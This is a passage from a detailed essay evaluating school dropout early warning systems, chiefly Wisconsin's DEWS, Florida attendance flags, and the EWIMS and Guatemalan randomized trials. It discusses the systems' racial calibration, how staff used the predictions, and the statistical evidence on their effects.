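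Lamba and colleagues instead tried different cut-offs for different groups. One of their four cases was a model to help El Salvador's education ministry find the 10,000 students, out of about 300,000, who were most likely not to return to school the next year. The researchers grouped students by age relative to grade, not by race. They chose a cut-off for each of the two groups so that the model would identify the same share of future dropouts in both, while still flagging 10,000 students in total. Across all four cases, only methods with separate cut-offs consistently removed the disparities, and they did so with no appreciable loss of accuracy.

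But a school should not always aim to catch an equal share of each group's nongraduates. In the invented Wisconsin example, the school flags 43% of the White nongraduates and 84% of the Black ones. To make these shares equal, it would have to flag more White students and fewer Black students. If the scores also behaved like those of DEWS, the White students it added would be at lower risk than the Black students it dropped. Correcting the scores makes more sense for a program that has limited places and aims to help the students at greatest risk. Separate cut-offs by race would also face a legal obstacle in the United States. A policy lawyer told The Markup (2023) that government use of race must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest.

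Other methods change the training. Gándara and colleagues tried four techniques. Giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups barely helped. The most effective technique built a fairness requirement into the training and reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but none of the four removed them. Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting Early Dropout* that they addressed gaps in false positive rates in a university model without affecting its calibration.

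### What the label itself may do

None of the students Feathers interviewed had known that DEWS existed. Black and Hispanic students said their schools already treated them differently from White students, and they feared hidden labels would reinforce educators' biases. Feathers thought the risk was greatest for new ninth graders, because school staff may see their labels before getting to know them.

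Two of the students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, later wrote about it for The Markup. They led the Black Student Union at Cudahy High School, near Milwaukee. Townsend thought the state should use the data to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labeling the children in them. Newton said the words "high risk" would discourage students who were already struggling. But students did not normally see their labels, so any harm would have to come mostly through the adults who saw them.

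Townsend's own experience shows how that could happen, although nothing in the account suggests DEWS was involved. After a year of uneven grades, Townsend's counselor declined to recommend Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes taught in high school. Newton and Townsend's parents encouraged Townsend to apply anyway, and Townsend was enjoying two of the courses when the account was written. A counselor who sees a red label next to a student's name might withhold that recommendation more often.

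A spokesperson for the state agency told PBS Wisconsin that the agency shared the concern about labels but needed a way to direct help: "I wish we didn't need a label to open those doors." The spokesperson had also told The Markup that the education system was systemically racist and that the predictions therefore reflected an existing inequality. This is a fair answer to the complaint that DEWS flagged more Black students. If Black students are less likely to graduate, a system that flagged every group equally often would miss many who need support. But the existing inequality does not explain the calibration finding, because when two students have the same chance of graduating and the White student gets the lower score, the difference comes from the model.

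*From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), a proposal for using AI to guide college students, warns that a risk label can lead staff to offer a student less support and so cause the predicted failure. It recommends measuring whether being flagged helps or harms students, but does not test this.

The best-known experiment on teachers' expectations used a positive label. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a California elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. They had picked the names at random. Among first and second graders, the named pupils' IQ scores then rose more than their classmates' scores. Later experiments had mixed results, and a 1984 review by Stephen Raudenbush found that the effect was strongest when teachers had known the pupils for no more than about two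 weeks. That finding supports Feathers's concern about new ninth graders. These experiments are weaker evidence about risk labels, because a teacher who sees one may expect less of the student, try harder to help, or do both.

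## Do teachers and counselors use the predictions?

Most Wisconsin districts logged in to the state's data portal, but evidence from Wisconsin, Montana and a randomized trial suggests that flagging a student often did not change the help they got. "Use" can mean that a school has access to the scores, that someone logs in to look at them, that staff discuss a flagged student, or that the school gives the student help it would not otherwise have given. The change in help matters most to the student but is the hardest to measure, so most published figures describe access or logins. For example, the U.S. Department of Education measured access when it found that 52% of public high schools had an early warning system.

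### Who logs in

Wisconsin's education agency gave Perdomo and colleagues its login records for 2018 to 2021. In a typical year, someone in about two thirds of districts logged in at least once. The researchers counted one login a year as use because staff could download every student's score in a single visit.

The login records probably overstate how many schools used DEWS. The logins were to WISEdash, the state's reporting tool for districts, so some users may have come for other data. The records also identify the district but not the school. When the researchers estimated the share of Wisconsin students whose scores someone had examined, one login in Milwaukee counted for every student in the city's schools. The estimate gives the most weight to large districts, which have many schools, though the researchers consider the problem minor because most districts have only one.

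The researchers also conclude, from weak correlations, that the districts with the greatest need tended to use DEWS the most. How regularly a district logged in correlated at −0.16 with its graduation rate and −0.01 with household income, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. The strongest correlation was with the district's population, at 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

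The Markup found less use when it informally surveyed districts for its 2023 investigation. Of the more than 400 districts in the state, 80 responded, and 30 of those (38%) said they used DEWS. The margin of error for 80 responses is about 10 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from two thirds. However, the districts that responded may have been unusual, and the survey came later than the login records.

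The two figures also measure different things. If both were right for the whole state, at least four in ten of the districts that logged in would not have described themselves as users. Some respondents may not have known what their colleagues were doing. Staff in Cudahy first told The Markup that they hadn't known about the predictions and weren't using them, but that their counselors were "excited about this resource". The superintendent replied "That certainly changes my perspective!!" after reading The Markup's findings about errors and race.

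### What Wisconsin schools did with the labels

High school counselors were the main users of the predictions and used them to decide which new ninth graders needed attention first, according to a personal communication that Perdomo and colleagues cite. In Kenosha, staff visited students at home during the summer. A visit takes a few hours and is unlikely to do much harm if the student would have graduated anyway.

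Racine's middle schools once used DEWS predictions to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. But DEWS did not predict violence or disruption, and it could give a high-risk label to a well-behaved student who had low test scores and had changed schools several times. The schools acted on the predictions, but in a way that could have left some students worse off than if the schools had ignored them.

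Staff had little preparation for deciding how to respond to a label. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" Sara Croney, the superintendent of Maple School District, told The Markup. Principals and other superintendents said they had received little training on how DEWS generated its predictions.

According to Clune and Knowles, the state held training sessions across Wisconsin on interpreting DEWS data and offered an action guide that covered combining the scores with a school's own records. Perdomo and colleagues report that the agency also worked with the Wisconsin Response to Intervention Center to organize on-site training for districts. But attendance was voluntary, and Clune and Knowles note that the amount of training depended on the agency's resources and competing demands. The training may not have reached many of the people who received the scores.

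The study of principals that Clune and Knowles cite should be the best evidence on what happened inside schools. The state ran it in middle schools with the Regional Educational Laboratory (REL) Midwest, a federally funded research center, and later released it unredacted after a public records request by Feathers (2023), *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study*. According to Clune and Knowles, DEWS was weakly linked to interventions partly for conceptual reasons and partly because of the tool itself. They concluded that the state needed to connect the predictions to the kinds of help schools already had. They also seem to say that many schools shared the scores beyond administrators, but they don't give a number.

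### Heavy and light users in Montana

Montana's upload records are better evidence of use than Wisconsin's logins. Montana schools had to upload their own data on attendance, behavior and grades to get scores, so each upload took some effort and suggests that someone wanted new scores. The system was free and voluntary. By 2018–19, 62 districts were taking part and had uploaded records for about a third of the state's students in grades 3 to 12.

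Clausen and colleagues divided schools into high adopters (at least three data uploads in a year), low adopters (one or two) and non-adopters. In places, though, they describe high adopters as schools with more than three uploads, or with two or more. Only 90 of 822 schools, or 11%, were high adopters. The table below converts their percentages into numbers of schools.

| Students in the school | Non-adopters | Low adopters | High adopters | High adopters as a share of all schools this size |
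|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 | 437 | 55 | 20 | 4% |
| 151–400 | 126 | 41 | 37 | 18% |
| 401–850 | 35 | 29 | 24 | 27% |
| Over 850 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 50% |

Large schools were much more likely to be heavy users. This may be partly because staff in small schools know their students. But Montana had only 172 high schools in 2019, so many of the schools in the table taught younger children, and staff at those schools had less reason to think about students dropping out.

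Some schools uploaded data for only some of their students. Preparing a file for everyone took work, and interviewees said that schools focused on the students they were already most concerned about. These schools lose one of the main benefits of an early warning system, which is identifying students nobody was worried about. They can still use the system to decide which of the students they uploaded need help most urgently, or to follow a student over time.

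The researchers interviewed 36 people from 15 schools in 2022 to find out why some schools used the system more than others. The principal seems to have mattered most. In schools that used the system heavily, principals explained what the data were for and made sure that counselors and teachers saw them. Some principals built their own dashboards for staff. These schools often brought the scores to regular meetings where a team matched students with increasing levels of support. They also emphasized training and building relationships with students more than other schools did. The researchers thought one-on-one coaching from the state was especially valuable.

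In schools that made little use of the system, the data rarely went beyond the principal and the school counselor. Teachers often could not see the scores, so they could not act on them. One user said the program at her school ended because district administrators did not support it, even though the district used data for other decisions.

These factors are plausible, but the interviews can't show that they caused heavier use. A principal who finds the scores helpful will probably upload data more often and speak well of the system. Only 18 of the 62 participating districts answered the invitation, so the schools were not a random sample. Each school that took part received $2,000 for its dropout prevention programs. The interviews took place after the pandemic, while the upload records cover the years before it.

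### How often a flag led to help

Clausen and colleagues also sent a survey to 154 people in 55 Montana districts, and only about 35 (23%) replied. Two figures from the survey suggest that schools often did not act on the flags, but both are hard to interpret.

The researchers describe the first figure, 48%, in two ways that mean different things. In their findings on implementation, they write that many schools intervened with students in the system "infrequently, less than half of the time (48%)". When they discuss graduation rates, they write that 48% of schools "did not use EWS data in most of their dropout prevention decisions". If teachers help every struggling student without looking at the scores, for example, all of the flagged students may get help even though none of the decisions to help them used the system's data. The questionnaire covered both the share of flagged students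 who received support and the share of interventions that used the data, so it does not settle which one the 48% refers to.

The researchers also report that 39% of schools with the system "did not use any data to intervene with their students", and they question whether these schools intervened at all. But the survey question closest to this figure covered only interventions made using early warning data. A school that answered "none" might still have used its own attendance records or report cards. The 39% may only have failed to use the system's data, which is less alarming than using no data.

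With about 35 replies, 48% is roughly 17 people and 39% roughly 14, so a few more answers could have changed either figure considerably. People who ignored the system were also probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so actual use was probably lower. The figures are too uncertain to apply to other states, but they suggest that staff commonly made decisions about at-risk students without the system, even in schools that had set it up.

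### What schools did when a trial asked them to use a system

Schools in Wisconsin and Montana decided for themselves how much to use the predictions. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned schools to adopt a system. In 2014–15, 37 high schools in three Midwestern states were assigned to the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), the team-based process described earlier, and 36 others continued their usual practices.

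According to REL Midwest's summary of the trial, *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, only two schools implemented the full model at a moderate or high level, and eight stopped using it during the year. Schools had trouble importing data into the tool, training new staff when team members left, and finding time for the work.

By the end of the year, EWIMS schools were more likely than control schools to report having an early warning system and a dedicated team for at-risk students. But they did not review data more often, or offer more interventions or different types of interventions. Fewer students in EWIMS schools were chronically absent or failed a course, so the program may still have helped.

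Schools may have offered the same help but given it to different students. A school with one tutor both before and after the trial would show no change in the number of interventions, even if the tutor had started working with students who needed tutoring more. To detect this, researchers would need to record who received help and why. Faria and colleagues call for research on which staff actions led to the improvements.

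Researchers planned to look more closely at what staff did in a later trial of a ninth-grade early warning program. IES, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Education, lists weekly logs, observations of the program's meetings and staff surveys among the trial's measures. Unlike login and upload counts, these records can show whether a team discussed flagged students.

The EWIMS trial also makes it harder to blame low use on complicated models. EWIMS is an indicator system, so staff could already see why it had flagged a student. A clearer explanation would not have solved their problems with data imports, staff turnover and time.

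### Why staff leave predictions unused

Studies provide less direct evidence on why staff ignore or override predictions than on how many use them. Wisconsin's login records do not record staff members' reasons, and Montana's survey went only to people who already had accounts. Most explanations come from users describing their difficulties or from researchers interpreting patterns of use.

Staff may use the predictions less when they already know their students. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that this is why small rural districts in Wisconsin logged in less. In Montana, most interviewees from small schools agreed that they knew their students well, but they still valued the system as extra evidence and as a way to monitor changes. These interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because 13 of the 15 schools interviewed had used the system, and people at small schools that never signed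 up might have answered differently.

Staff who know a student can also misjudge the student's risk. Clausen and colleagues point out that staff are especially likely to overlook students who have never had behavior problems but show other signs of risk. A counselor may be slower to notice a quiet girl whose grades and attendance are slipping than a boy who is often sent to the office. But a counselor who overrides a flag may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that a family crisis is now over. Schools could learn whether overrides are more often right or wrong by recording them and checking later whether those students graduated.

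Another problem is that DEWS had no data from the current school year, so a student who started skipping school in September could still appear to be at low risk. Four of the 15 Montana schools interviewed had switched from the state's system to one built into their student records software, usually Infinite Campus. Interviewees liked that these tools could update risk scores more often, and staff did not need to upload anything. Schools may therefore make little use of a state system because they prefer another source of predictions, and some Wisconsin districts that never logged in may have had one too.

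Lack of time is the best-documented obstacle, since schools in the EWIMS trial named it. Clune and Knowles call staff time the most critical resource for these systems. If an average US counselor has about 47 high-risk students, as in the earlier example using Wisconsin's proportions, reviewing each student once for 15 minutes would take almost 12 hours, not including tutoring, follow-up or meetings with parents.

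Staff also get little chance to learn whether the predictions are worth their time. A counselor who sees a high-risk label for an eighth grader will not know for more than four years whether that student graduates on time, and by then the student may have left the district. Even if the student graduates, the counselor can't tell whether the label was wrong or the help worked.

Finally, a school may have nothing to offer the students on the list. For example, the list may have 50 names when the school's tutoring program has only five places, all of them filled. Gillani and colleagues note that school leaders may struggle to match interventions to a model's output, and that there is no standard answer to which students a school is then obliged to help.

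Wisconsin's schools got DEWS, a new way to find students who needed help, at a time when they had less money to provide it. In 2011 the state's education agency asked for $20 million for "Every Child a Graduate", a grant program that would have sent money directly to struggling districts. The governor did not fund the grants and instead cut nearly $800 million from public school funding over two years. The Markup reports that the agency then turned to technology to narrow its graduation gaps, and began piloting DEWS in 2012.

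## Does being labeled high risk change a student's outcome?

In Wisconsin, a high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. In a Florida district, flags for absence seem to have improved attendance slightly among better-off students, but there was no detectable change among low-income students.

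### How a cut-off can stand in for an experiment

Comparing graduation rates between high-risk and low-risk students can't show the label's effect. High-risk students in Wisconsin graduated less often, but DEWS labeled them high risk because they were already less likely to graduate. A fair comparison needs students who are alike except for the label.

A regression discontinuity design compares students just above and below a cut-off. Wisconsin's cut-off was 78.5, and subtracting the usual 3-point margin of error put the threshold for high risk at 75.5. A student who scored 75.4 was labeled high risk and appeared in red on the school's list, while a student who scored 75.6 was labeled moderate risk and appeared in yellow. The 0.2-point difference means almost nothing, since an extra day of absence or a small change in the training data could produce it.

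If the label has no effect, graduation rates should rise smoothly with scores through the cut-off. A label that helps should produce a jump at the cut-off, because students just below it would graduate at higher rates than the trend predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues define the effect they want to estimate like this (with scores here on the 0 to 100 scale):

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5]

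Y(high) is 1 if a student would graduate on time with the high-risk label and 0 if not. Y(moderate) is the same student's outcome with the moderate-risk label. E means the average, and u is the score plus the margin. So τ is the average effect of switching the label from moderate to high on the chance of on-time graduation, for students exactly at the cut-off.

No student gets both labels, so the researchers estimated τ by comparing different students. They took everyone whose u was within 1 point of the 78.5 cut-off. They fitted one straight line to the graduation outcomes of students below the cut-off and another to those of students above it, then measured the gap between the two lines at 78.5. They repeated this for the boundary between low and moderate risk, using the score minus the margin.

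The method fails if someone can change scores to move chosen students across the cut-off. CLEAR's *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024), a guide from the US Department of Labor's evidence clearinghouse, gives the example of supervisors who score employees for entry to a program and, if they know the cut-off, can adjust the scores of the people they want to include. This was unlikely in Wisconsin, where the state's software calculated the scores from the previous year's records. Perdomo and colleagues also found no sign that scores bunched on one side of the cut-off, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and demographics.

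### The Wisconsin estimates

| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are positive, but both intervals include zero. If the high-risk label had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least 4.8 points from zero about one time in six. The researchers also report a 75% interval for this label, 0.8 to 8.7, which excludes zero. That is weak evidence of an effect, because a 75% interval misses the true value one time in four.

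An effect of 4.8 points would be large. The researchers note that it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. It would be surprising if a color on a list had that much effect, especially since staff in many schools seem to have made decisions about at-risk students without the predictions. If the label did help, the true effect was probably smaller than the estimate.

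The estimate also depends on how close to the cut-off students must be to be included. It falls to 2.4 points (−2.5 to 7.3) when the analysis includes students up to 2 points away, and rises to 5.7 (−4 to 15.5) when it includes only those within half a point. Perdomo and colleagues say their conclusions are largely insensitive to this choice, which is true of the conclusion that the effect could be zero, but the estimate of "about 5 points" is less stable.

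### How large an effect the study could detect

The study could reliably detect an effect of the high-risk label only if the true effect were at least about 9.7 points. The label's 95% interval is 13.6 points wide and extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error is 13.6 ÷ 3.92, or about 3.5 points. By the usual convention, reliable detection means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors.

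Of the moderate-risk students, 83% graduated on time, so about 17 in every 100 did not. The study could reliably detect an effect only if the label got more than half of those 17 students to graduate on time. Even programs designed to prevent dropout rarely seem to do this well. Clausen and colleagues write that many of the programs tried over the last 40 years had disappointing results.

If the true effect was the estimated 4.8 points, the study had about a 28% chance of finding a significant result. If it was 2 points, the chance was about 9%. Detecting an effect of 3 points reliably would take nearly 20,000 students within a point of the cut-off, more than ten times as many as the study had. The researchers started with 215,000 students, but few had scores that close to the cut-off.

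The study's failure to detect an effect does not show that there was none, and an effect too small for it to detect could still be worth having. Wisconsin had about 54,000 eighth graders in each cohort, of whom roughly 5,900 would have been labeled high risk at the usual rate. If the label raised their graduation rate by 1 percentage point, about 60 more students would graduate on time each year, and the scores cost the state almost nothing to deliver.

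The results are more informative about harm, because the interval makes it unlikely that the high-risk label lowered the graduation rate by more than 2 percentage points among students near the cut-off. This should somewhat reassure people who worry that labels lower teachers' expectations. But the worry is greatest for students of color, and the evidence about them is weaker. For non-White students, the estimated effect was +1.8 points, with an interval from −7 to 10.7, so the label could have lowered or raised their graduation rate considerably.

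### How "no evidence" became "no effect"

The best-known account of these results is more negative than the final paper. In April 2023 The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported that DEWS "has had no effect on graduation rates" for the students it labeled high risk. Perdomo and colleagues wrote more cautiously in the abstract of the draft they posted that month that "we find no evidence that it has led to improved graduation rates".

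The estimates above come from the paper's September 2023 revision. Perdomo and colleagues published a later version in June 2025 at a computer science conference on fairness and accountability. In its abstract, they write that DEWS "may have caused a single-digit percentage increase" in graduation rates, but that their analysis cannot reliably rule out that there was no benefit.

The later wording fits the numbers better. "No evidence" is defensible if it means no statistically significant result, but many readers will take it to mean that the researchers found the system didn't work. A school board that read only The Markup's 2023 summary could have concluded that a study had settled the question. Wisconsin used DEWS for over a decade, but the most direct study of its effect on graduation can't show whether the label was useless or very valuable.

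### Flags for absence in a Florida district

Yusuf Canbolat used the same kind of design to study attendance in Pasco County, a district of more than 80,000 students near Tampa. The district uses an indicator system that flags students as "at risk" after 7 absences and "off track" after 18, according to *Do Early Warning Systems Work?* from Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research. Each flag prompts teachers and social workers to contact the family. Canbolat used data from 2020–21 and 2021–22 and published the study online in February 2024.

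Neither flag had a detectable effect on students overall. When Canbolat divided students by family income, only the better-off students flagged as off track benefited. *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief Canbolat wrote for CEEP, a research center at Indiana University, reports an improvement of 1.3 percentage points, or 22%. Harvard CEPR reports a larger improvement, from 5.9% to 4.0%. Both reports imply a starting rate of 5.9%, since 1.3 is 22% of 5.9, so they differ only in how far the rate fell.

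It is less clear what the rate measures. Both accounts call it chronic absence, which normally means the share of students who miss at least 10% of the school year. But 5.9% would be a very low share among students who had recently missed about 10% of the year. KQED's *Early warning systems fall short in combating absenteeism at school* instead describes a rise of 1 to 2 points in these students' attendance the following year. If the rate is the share of school days missed, which seems more likely, being flagged added two or three days of attendance in a 180-day year.

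Even this result may be partly luck. Only one of the four comparisons (two flags, each in two income groups) was significant. If the flags had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be an almost one in five chance of at least one significant result. The Wisconsin study also offers little support for the idea that labels help better-off students more. The estimated effect of the high-risk label was smaller for students from low-income families than for all students (2.8 points against 4.8), but that of the moderate-risk label was larger (4.4 against 2.2). All of these estimates are very uncertain.

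A small sample is a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement among low-income students. KQED reports that four out of five off-track students came from low-income families. If the same was true near the cut-off, Canbolat had much more data on low-income students than on the group that improved, and would probably have detected an effect of similar size. So in this district, the flag for serious absence probably did less for low-income students, who made up most of the off-track group.

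Canbolat suggests that calls and letters work better when a family has the means to act on them. A parent who learns that a child has missed 18 days may be able to pay for counseling or change a work schedule. A call helps much less when a family has just lost its housing or a teenager stays home to look after younger siblings. Teachers and social workers described barriers like these in focus groups after the main analysis. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not examine why only some students improved, as Sparks (2024) points out in *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost*.

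The earlier (yellow) flag, at 7 absences, helped neither group, although these systems are promoted mainly as a way to catch problems early. One likely reason is that it covered so many students. About 28% of students were at risk, more than 22,000 in a district of 80,000, and another 16% were off track. Canbolat told KQED that schools could not deal with that many students and concentrated on the most severe cases. The yellow flag was therefore unlikely to make much difference, however well it predicted later absence.

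The Florida design also has weaknesses that Wisconsin's does not. School staff record the absences and can know when a student is one day short of a flag. The 18-day cut-off is also about 10% of the school year, the usual threshold for chronic absence. CLEAR requires that a cut-off trigger nothing except the program under study. If Pasco's schools did anything else for students who became chronically absent, the estimated effect of the flag would include the effect of that help.

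### What a comparison at the cut-off misses

In Wisconsin, the jump at the cut-off measures the effect of the color, not the score. A counselor who ignored the colors and worked up from the lowest score would treat students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 alike, so there would be no jump even if DEWS had led the counselor to students who badly needed help. There would also be no jump at the state's cut-off in a school that set its own, as the state allowed.

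The estimate also averages over students whose labels nobody acted on. Suppose the high-risk label brought extra help to one student in five, and the help raised those students' chances of graduating by 20 percentage points. The average effect would be 4 points, probably too small for the study to detect. Perdomo and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including only districts that logged in to the state's data portal at least once a year. But the login records begin in 2018, and the students in the study were in eighth grade from 2013–14 to 2016–17, so some of those districts may not have looked at the labels at the time.

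Students near the cut-off are also not the most likely to need help. Their predicted chance of graduating was about 75%, and they graduated at a higher rate than that. The label might have mattered more for a student with a score of 40, or it might have mattered less if everyone at the school already knew that the student was in trouble. Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, call estimates like these "necessarily local". They propose a way to extend them when different groups face different cut-offs, which assumes that the groups' outcomes would otherwise follow parallel trends. Researchers might have been able to try this if Wisconsin had recorded which schools set and acted on their own cut-offs.

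Perdomo and colleagues ran one test that covers students at every score. If the predictions changed what happened to students, knowing a student's DEWS score and label should help predict graduation, even for someone who already has all the data that went into the score. The test only works if students with the same data get different predictions, which can happen because Wisconsin trained a new model each year. Adding the scores and labels to the researchers' own model raised its AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. But the researchers caution that the predictions may not have varied enough from year to year for the test to work. AUC also measures how well a model ranks all students, so it would be hard to see in it a gain of a few points in the graduation rate of the 11% labeled high risk.

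Neither study can show the effect of having an early warning system at all, because the students on both sides of the cut-off attend schools that have one. If DEWS led a school to hire another counselor who helped everyone, students on both sides would benefit, and the jump at the cut-off would not include that benefit. The jump can also overstate the benefit. Suppose a school gives its only tutoring place to a student in red instead of an almost identical student in yellow. The tutoring may make the student in red more likely to graduate, but it would have helped the other student just as much. The comparison would show a benefit from the label even though the school as a whole had gained nothing. Measuring the total effect requires comparing schools that have a system with schools that do not.

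Finally, the Wisconsin study had no records of which students received tutoring, counseling or home visits. If the label had no effect, the reason could be that schools gave students in red and yellow the same help, or that they gave students in red more help and it didn't work. In the first case, the state should get schools to act on the labels, and in the second, it should look for better help to offer.

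## Do schools with an early warning system do better than schools without one?

Randomized trials suggest that adopting an early warning system can modestly reduce chronic absence, course failure or dropout, but none has shown that it raises high school graduation rates. In the largest trial, in Guatemala, schools that received training and a manual did about as well as schools that also received a list of their at-risk students.

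Unlike the Wisconsin study of risk labels by Perdomo and colleagues, these trials compare whole schools, so their results also include any benefit to students who were not flagged.

### Two trials in US high schools

The trial of EWIMS, the indicator system that 37 Midwestern high schools adopted in 2014–15, included 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school. The schools assigned to EWIMS were similar to the 36 control schools beforehand. Faria and colleagues report these results after one year:

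| Share of students who | EWIMS schools | Control schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of instructional time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed one or more courses | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a grade point average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Were suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate in four years | 14% | 14% | No |

In a school with 500 students in these two grades, the first two differences would mean about 20 fewer chronically absent students and 25 fewer students failing a course. Grade point averages were also slightly higher in EWIMS schools (2.98 against 2.87). This difference was statistically significant, but the share of students with a low average did not clearly differ.

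These effects are large for a program that most schools barely implemented. Besides redirecting their existing help, staff may have paid more attention to absences and failing grades because of the project. Some of the improvement may also have been only in the records, since a teacher who knows that a team is counting course failures may be more willing to pass a borderline student. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

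Results were weaker in a trial of a ninth-grade early warning program in 41 high schools. Martha Mac Iver and colleagues reported in 2019 that the program had no detectable effect on the trial's two main outcomes, but that fewer students in the program schools were chronically absent. The difference in absence could be due to chance, since it was not a main outcome, but EWIMS also reduced chronic absence, so chance is a less likely explanation for either finding.

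### Why better attendance need not mean more graduates

Absences and course failures predicted dropout well in the Philadelphia and Chicago studies, but reducing them may not prevent dropout. Faria and colleagues caution, when discussing their own results, that the research linking these indicators to graduation is correlational.

Suppose a girl misses 20 days in a 180-day school year because she looks after a younger brother. After several calls from the school, she misses only 17, which puts her just below the 10% threshold for chronic absence. She still has the family duties that may eventually make her leave school. A school could improve its chronic absence figures considerably by getting many students to attend a few more days, enough to fall below the threshold. A student who fails one course instead of none may still earn enough credits to graduate, or may make up the credit in summer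 school. This could explain why course failure fell in EWIMS schools while the share of students short of credits stayed at 14%.

Even if better attendance causes more students to graduate, the effect would probably be small. For example, suppose 60% of chronically absent students graduate, compared with 90% of other students, and absence causes the entire difference. Reducing chronic absence by 4 percentage points would then raise the graduation rate by 4% of 30 points, or 1.2 points. A change that small would be hard to detect in a trial of 73 schools.

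The EWIMS trial was also not designed to measure graduation. The control schools had agreed to wait only one year before adopting the system, so by the time the students were old enough to graduate, no control group would have remained.

### Guatemala's trial in 4,000 schools

The Guatemalan trial measured whether pupils stayed in school, which is closer to the outcome these systems are meant to improve. About a third of the country's pupils leave between sixth and seventh grade, when they move from primary to lower secondary school. In 2018 the education ministry tested a program called ENTRE in 4,000 primary schools with help from the World Bank. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) reports the results. Haimovich and colleagues revised the working paper in October 2025, with a fourth author, as *Preventing School Dropout at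 Scale*.

The researchers randomly divided the schools into four groups of 1,000. One was a control group. The other three received these versions of the program:

- **Training and manual.** Principals and sixth-grade teachers attended a half-day session on preventing dropout and took home a short manual. Principals also received a letter from the education minister.
- **Training, manual and list.** Schools also received the names of sixth graders at high risk of leaving, according to a statistical model.
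- **Training, manual, list and reminders.** Principals also saw five monthly messages when they logged in to the ministry's website, including a promise of public recognition for schools that reduced dropout the most.

In the training, teachers practiced motivating pupils by explaining how much more people earn in Guatemala if they stay in school longer. Trainers showed teachers where to find the ministry's scholarship forms for families that could not afford secondary school, and stressed that poor families often need help filling them out. They also encouraged teachers to focus on the pupils at greatest risk, using their own judgment if they had no list.

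Across the three groups, the program reduced dropout by 1.3 percentage points (95% interval about 0.5 to 2.1), or about 4% of the rate before the program. With the program, roughly 347 of every 1,000 sixth graders dropped out, instead of 360.

About 80% of the schools assigned to the program said they had received the manual, but so did 32% of the control schools. Assignment raised the share of schools with the manual by only about 48 points. If the program's whole effect came through schools that got the manual because of their assignment, the effect in those schools was about 1.3 ÷ 0.48 = 2.7 points. Haimovich and colleagues estimate 3.1 points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 5.6, using pupils in schools that answered the question about the manual.

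This second estimate relies on what principals remembered the following spring. In the control group, 11% wrongly said they had received a list of at-risk pupils, when the ministry had made none for their schools. If control schools also over-reported receiving the manual, the effect in participating schools was smaller than 3.1 points.

### How solid is the Guatemalan result?

Random assignment happened to put schools with higher dropout in the program group. Before the program, about 36% of sixth graders in the program schools dropped out, compared with 34% in the control schools. The researchers therefore compared how dropout changed in each group rather than just the rates afterward. Without other adjustments, dropout fell by 1.0 percentage point more in the program schools. Since those schools started about 2 points higher, their dropout rate after the program would still have been about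 1 point above the control schools' rate.

Measuring changes is reasonable if the initial gap was permanent, for example because the program schools happened to be in poorer places. But if part of the gap came from an unusually bad year in the program schools, that part would have shrunk without any program, and the researchers would have counted the shrinkage as a benefit. If half a point of the gap was temporary, that would account for more than a third of the estimated effect.

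To check for this kind of problem, the researchers repeated the analysis on the two years before the program. They found an effect of zero and consider this strong evidence that the two groups had been following the same trend. However, the paper reports a standard error of 0.000 for this test, compared with 0.004 for the main analysis, which had about as many pupils. A real comparison is unlikely to be that precise. The researchers adjusted for each pupil's predicted risk, using a model that took the school into account and was fitted to data from the same period. This adjustment may have removed any difference between the groups, in which case the test would have given zero even if the trends had differed.

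The researchers also registered the trial late. The registry entry, *Early Warning Systems for dropout prevention* (Adelman, Haimovich and Vazquez, 2019), dates from April 2019, almost a year after the training and the same month they measured dropout. Registration is supposed to show that researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the data. Dropout is the first outcome listed and was the program's stated purpose, so there is little reason to suspect that they picked it afterward. But the entry also lists grades and whether pupils reach upper secondary school, and the 2021 paper does not report results for either.

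I still think this is the best evidence that such a program can keep pupils in school, because it covers so many schools and the benefit was largest where we would expect it. The estimated reduction was 2.9 points for the pupils at the highest risk and about zero for those at the lowest. It was 2.0 points in larger schools and 0.5 points in smaller ones, where many teachers taught several grades at once and said they had no time for the program.

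The trial left out the smallest primary schools and areas with few secondary schools. The effect would probably be smaller in the rest of the country, because principals can't persuade children to go on to secondary school where there isn't one nearby.

### What the list of names added

If the list were the most important part of the program, schools that received it should have done better than schools that received only the training and manual. They did not:

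| Version of the program | Change in dropout, all pupils | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and manual | −1.5 points | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Training, manual and list | −1.1 points | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Training, manual, list and reminders | −1.3 points | −1.3 | −1.3 |

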